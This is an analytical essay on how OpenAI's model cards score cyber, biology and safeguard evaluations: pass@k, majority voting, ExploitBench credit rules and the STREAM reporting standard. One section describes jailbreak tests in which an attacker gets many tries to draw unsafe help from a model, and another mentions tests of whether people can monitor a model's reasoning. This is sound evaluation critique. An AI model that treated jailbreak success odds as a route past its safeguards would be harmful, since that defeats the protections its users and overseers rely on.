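OpenAI reports that Sol scored 97.06% on its capture-the-flag set, but the text doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. The set has 63 challenges, which OpenAI chose because GPT-5.3 Codex rarely solved them even with a lot of computation. Since 97.06% of 63 is 61.15, the figure can't be the percentage of challenges solved. It could be an average success rate only if Sol made at least 20 attempts at each challenge. It could also be a pass@12 estimate from 16 attempts, the number OpenAI used in 2025. Solving 33 out of 34 tasks would also give 97.06%, and OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks, though this may be a coincidence.

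The same score can describe very different models under these methods. A model with an average success rate of 97% hardly ever fails, but a model that solved each challenge in only a quarter of its attempts would also have a pass@12 of about 97%.

The laboratory test scores suggest that OpenAI has stopped using majority voting on at least one test. In August, Luna scored 82.97% on the tacit-knowledge test, with refusals counted as successes. That is about 49.8 out of 60, but grading one majority answer per question would have given a whole number. The score is consistent with an average over at least 23 attempts per question, or with a calculation in which some questions had fewer attempts than others.

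Four weeks later, both of Astra's scores on the same test were whole numbers. With 23 attempts per question, this would happen only about once in 500 times, so OpenAI may have changed its method between the two cards. The method looks more stable on ProtocolQA, because Sol's 44.14% and Astra's score both fit three attempts per question.

The threshold on the tacit-knowledge test is still 80%, the score experts reached when OpenAI pooled their answers. In 2024 OpenAI also took a vote among the model's answers. If it now averages them instead, newer models would look slightly weaker against the threshold on any question set where voting helps, because the threshold still comes from pooled answers.

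OpenAI's description of VCT also changed. The August card lists 350 questions and the September card lists 322, but both give the same expert scores. OpenAI may have switched to SecureBio's final set between the two cards, or it may have already been using that set and corrected the description.

By September, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and the capture-the-flag set because models had saturated them. It now relies partly on ExploitBench, in which the model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The benchmark tracks 16 signs of progress on each flaw, and OpenAI counts every sign that the model shows in any of five attempts. Running code of the attacker's choice earns full credit, even if the model does it in only one of the five attempts.

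This score can be higher than the best single attempt's score. Suppose two attempts each show eight of the 16 signs, with four in common. Each attempt alone would score 50%, but together they show 12 signs and score 75%.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. A perfect score doesn't show how often the model succeeds, and it may include successes that came from memory. In one task OpenAI describes, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but got full credit by exploiting a different known flaw it recalled. OpenAI suspects such recall inflated the results, so it built a second version of the benchmark with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

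OpenAI slightly changed its ExploitBench scoring after the first GPT-5.6 card to match the benchmark's public leaderboard more closely. The change raised scores a little, so it accounts for part of any difference between figures published before and after it.

### Repeated attempts in tests of safeguards

OpenAI is more explicit about repeated attempts when it tests safeguards. In one set of tests, an attacker tries to get unsafe help from the model using jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat its safety training. If the attacker is allowed n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports this success rate for a range of values of n.

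The attacker's pass@n is 1 minus the model's success rate. If each jailbreak has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the model's success rate is 99% against one attempt and 37% against 100. OpenAI already has the data to plot a similar curve for its cyber ranges, with any budget up to 16 attempts.

OpenAI warns that the jailbreak results vary more when the attacker is allowed many attempts, because both the model and the grader have to get every attempt right. If the grader wrongly marks one safe reply as unsafe, the model fails the whole test, just as one false success is enough for a pass under pass@k.

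OpenAI also gives the number of attempts for its tests of whether people can monitor Astra's reasoning. It sampled three answers to each of 400 WMDP questions, made three attempts at each of 50 software tasks, and ran another set of coding tasks ten times each. It reports 95% confidence intervals for the first two. In the text, OpenAI gives no such details for the four laboratory tests, which it uses to decide whether Astra needs safeguards for biology. The missing figures would be of very little use to a malicious reader, so secrecy is not a convincing reason to leave them out.

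### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, addresses most of these gaps. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one that earns full credit. The table lists the four criteria most directly relevant to sampling.

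| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | List the methods, including prompts, tools and sampling strategy (such as best-of-n) | Describe them in detail, with limits on time or tokens and settings such as temperature |
| Performance | Give the most suitable statistics, such as the mean or maximum | Label them clearly and explain the choice |
| Uncertainty | Give a confidence interval or similar measure | State the number of runs |
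| Other test conditions | Report results with, for example, different safeguards or tools, or state that there were none | Give summary statistics, or explain why there were no such tests |

A developer can meet the minimum by reporting only a confidence interval, but needs to include the number of runs for full credit. Varying the sampling strategy normally doesn't count as testing under other conditions, so reporting both pass@1 and pass@12 would earn no credit under that criterion.

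McCaslin and colleagues leave the choice of statistic to the developer, but they expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases. The mean shows the model's typical behavior, and the maximum shows its most worrying behavior. They argue that the maximum may deserve extra weight because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm, and they cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on this point.

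The maximum score in STREAM's sample text is the score of the best complete run through the test, which is different from pass@k. If a model has a 47% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and an evaluator runs the test ten times, the best run will score about 55%. Pass@10, which takes the best attempt at each question separately, will be 99.8%. A report that gives only "the maximum over ten attempts" could mean either.

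Some of STREAM's sample wording is similarly ambiguous. In one invented example, the evaluators produce five responses to each question and keep the "highest-scoring" one. The example doesn't specify whether a judge picks the response or the evaluators use the answer key, so the result could be best-of-5 or pass@5. The evaluators can also produce up to three more responses when the first ones score badly. If they use the answer key to pick, those extra responses would raise a blind guesser's score on a four-option test from 76% to 90%.

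In another invented example, a model's score rises from 52.6% to 63.7% when the evaluators switch from the mean of five runs to best-of-5 and also give the model more computing resources. A reader can't tell how much of the 11-point gain comes from the change in scoring.

The sample confidence interval appears to cover only the variation between runs, so it probably leaves out the uncertainty from variation between questions. The invented model has a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and an interval of about five points either way. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten and multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.1 points, which matches that interval. STREAM lets evaluators choose the measure of uncertainty, so two reports could both get full credit with intervals that measure different kinds of uncertainty.

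These are flaws in the examples more than in the criteria. A developer that closely followed the elicitation and performance criteria would have to name its sampling strategy and explain its choice of score, which would clear up most of what is unclear in OpenAI's 2026 cards. OpenAI's explanation for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench comes close to meeting STREAM's criteria, although CVE-Bench is a cyber test and STREAM so far covers only chemistry and biology.

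In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues refer evaluators to best practices from AISI for drawing out a model's full ability, rather than explaining how to do it themselves. They cite the European Commission, among others, for the view that only the best available methods reveal a model's upper limits. If a developer considers some details too sensitive to publish, they recommend showing those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the report.

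### How three reports compared with the standard

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three reports against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed at the time. Developers with less detailed reports would presumably have done worse.

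None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation, included an example question, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues summarized, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none.

The table shows how many criteria each developer met, at least in part, for its best-documented test.

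| Report | Best-documented test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | LAB-Bench tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT and WMDP | 5 of 19 |

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind gave labeled confidence intervals for its VCT results. But it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included.

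Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own standard. To limit bias, two of them usually assessed each test separately before all three discussed it, and they invited the companies to object to the results. They acknowledge that others could reach different judgments from the same criteria. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

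OpenAI's 2026 cards only partly support that impression. The August card describes a majority rule for the tests of Critical capability in biology. Two of the three tests came out below their thresholds, so OpenAI skipped the third, which could no longer change the overall conclusion. Stating the rule comes closer to meeting STREAM's criteria, since readers can see which combination of results would have mattered. However, the text of the 2026 cards omits the number of answers behind the tacit-knowledge score, which the 2024 card reported for GPT-4o on the same test.

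### Two versions of the same virology test

Reed and colleagues use VCT to show that an apparently small change of method can hide an improvement. OpenAI's report on o3 used a single-select version of the test, in which the model picks one correct option, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested the two models with its recommended select-all format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

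Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than its predecessor at troubleshooting virology experiments. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that a better model no longer gets a better score. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. Under STREAM, developers should state which version of a test they used and explain any departure from the recommended one.

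The format may not be the whole explanation, because the early version of VCT in the o3 report had a slightly different set of questions. The tie could also be partly luck. With about 350 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two models that score 59% is around seven points if their results are independent.

Majority voting may also have contributed. If OpenAI scored VCT by consensus@32, as it did multiple-choice biology questions, the 59% scores came from majority votes, while SecureBio averaged single attempts. Voting can hide differences in reliability. Suppose o1 answers a question correctly 60% of the time and o3 does so 90% of the time. If the wrong answers are spread over several options, the correct answer will almost always win a vote over 32 samples, so both models will get full credit even though their pass@1 scores on the question are 30 points apart.

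The difference in format also complicates a comparison in Reed and colleagues' paper. To show why a human baseline is useful, they added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But on VCT, the experts took the harder select-all version while Gemini took the single-select one, which makes Gemini look better against the virologists than it would have on the same version. They disclose the mismatch in the chart's caption.
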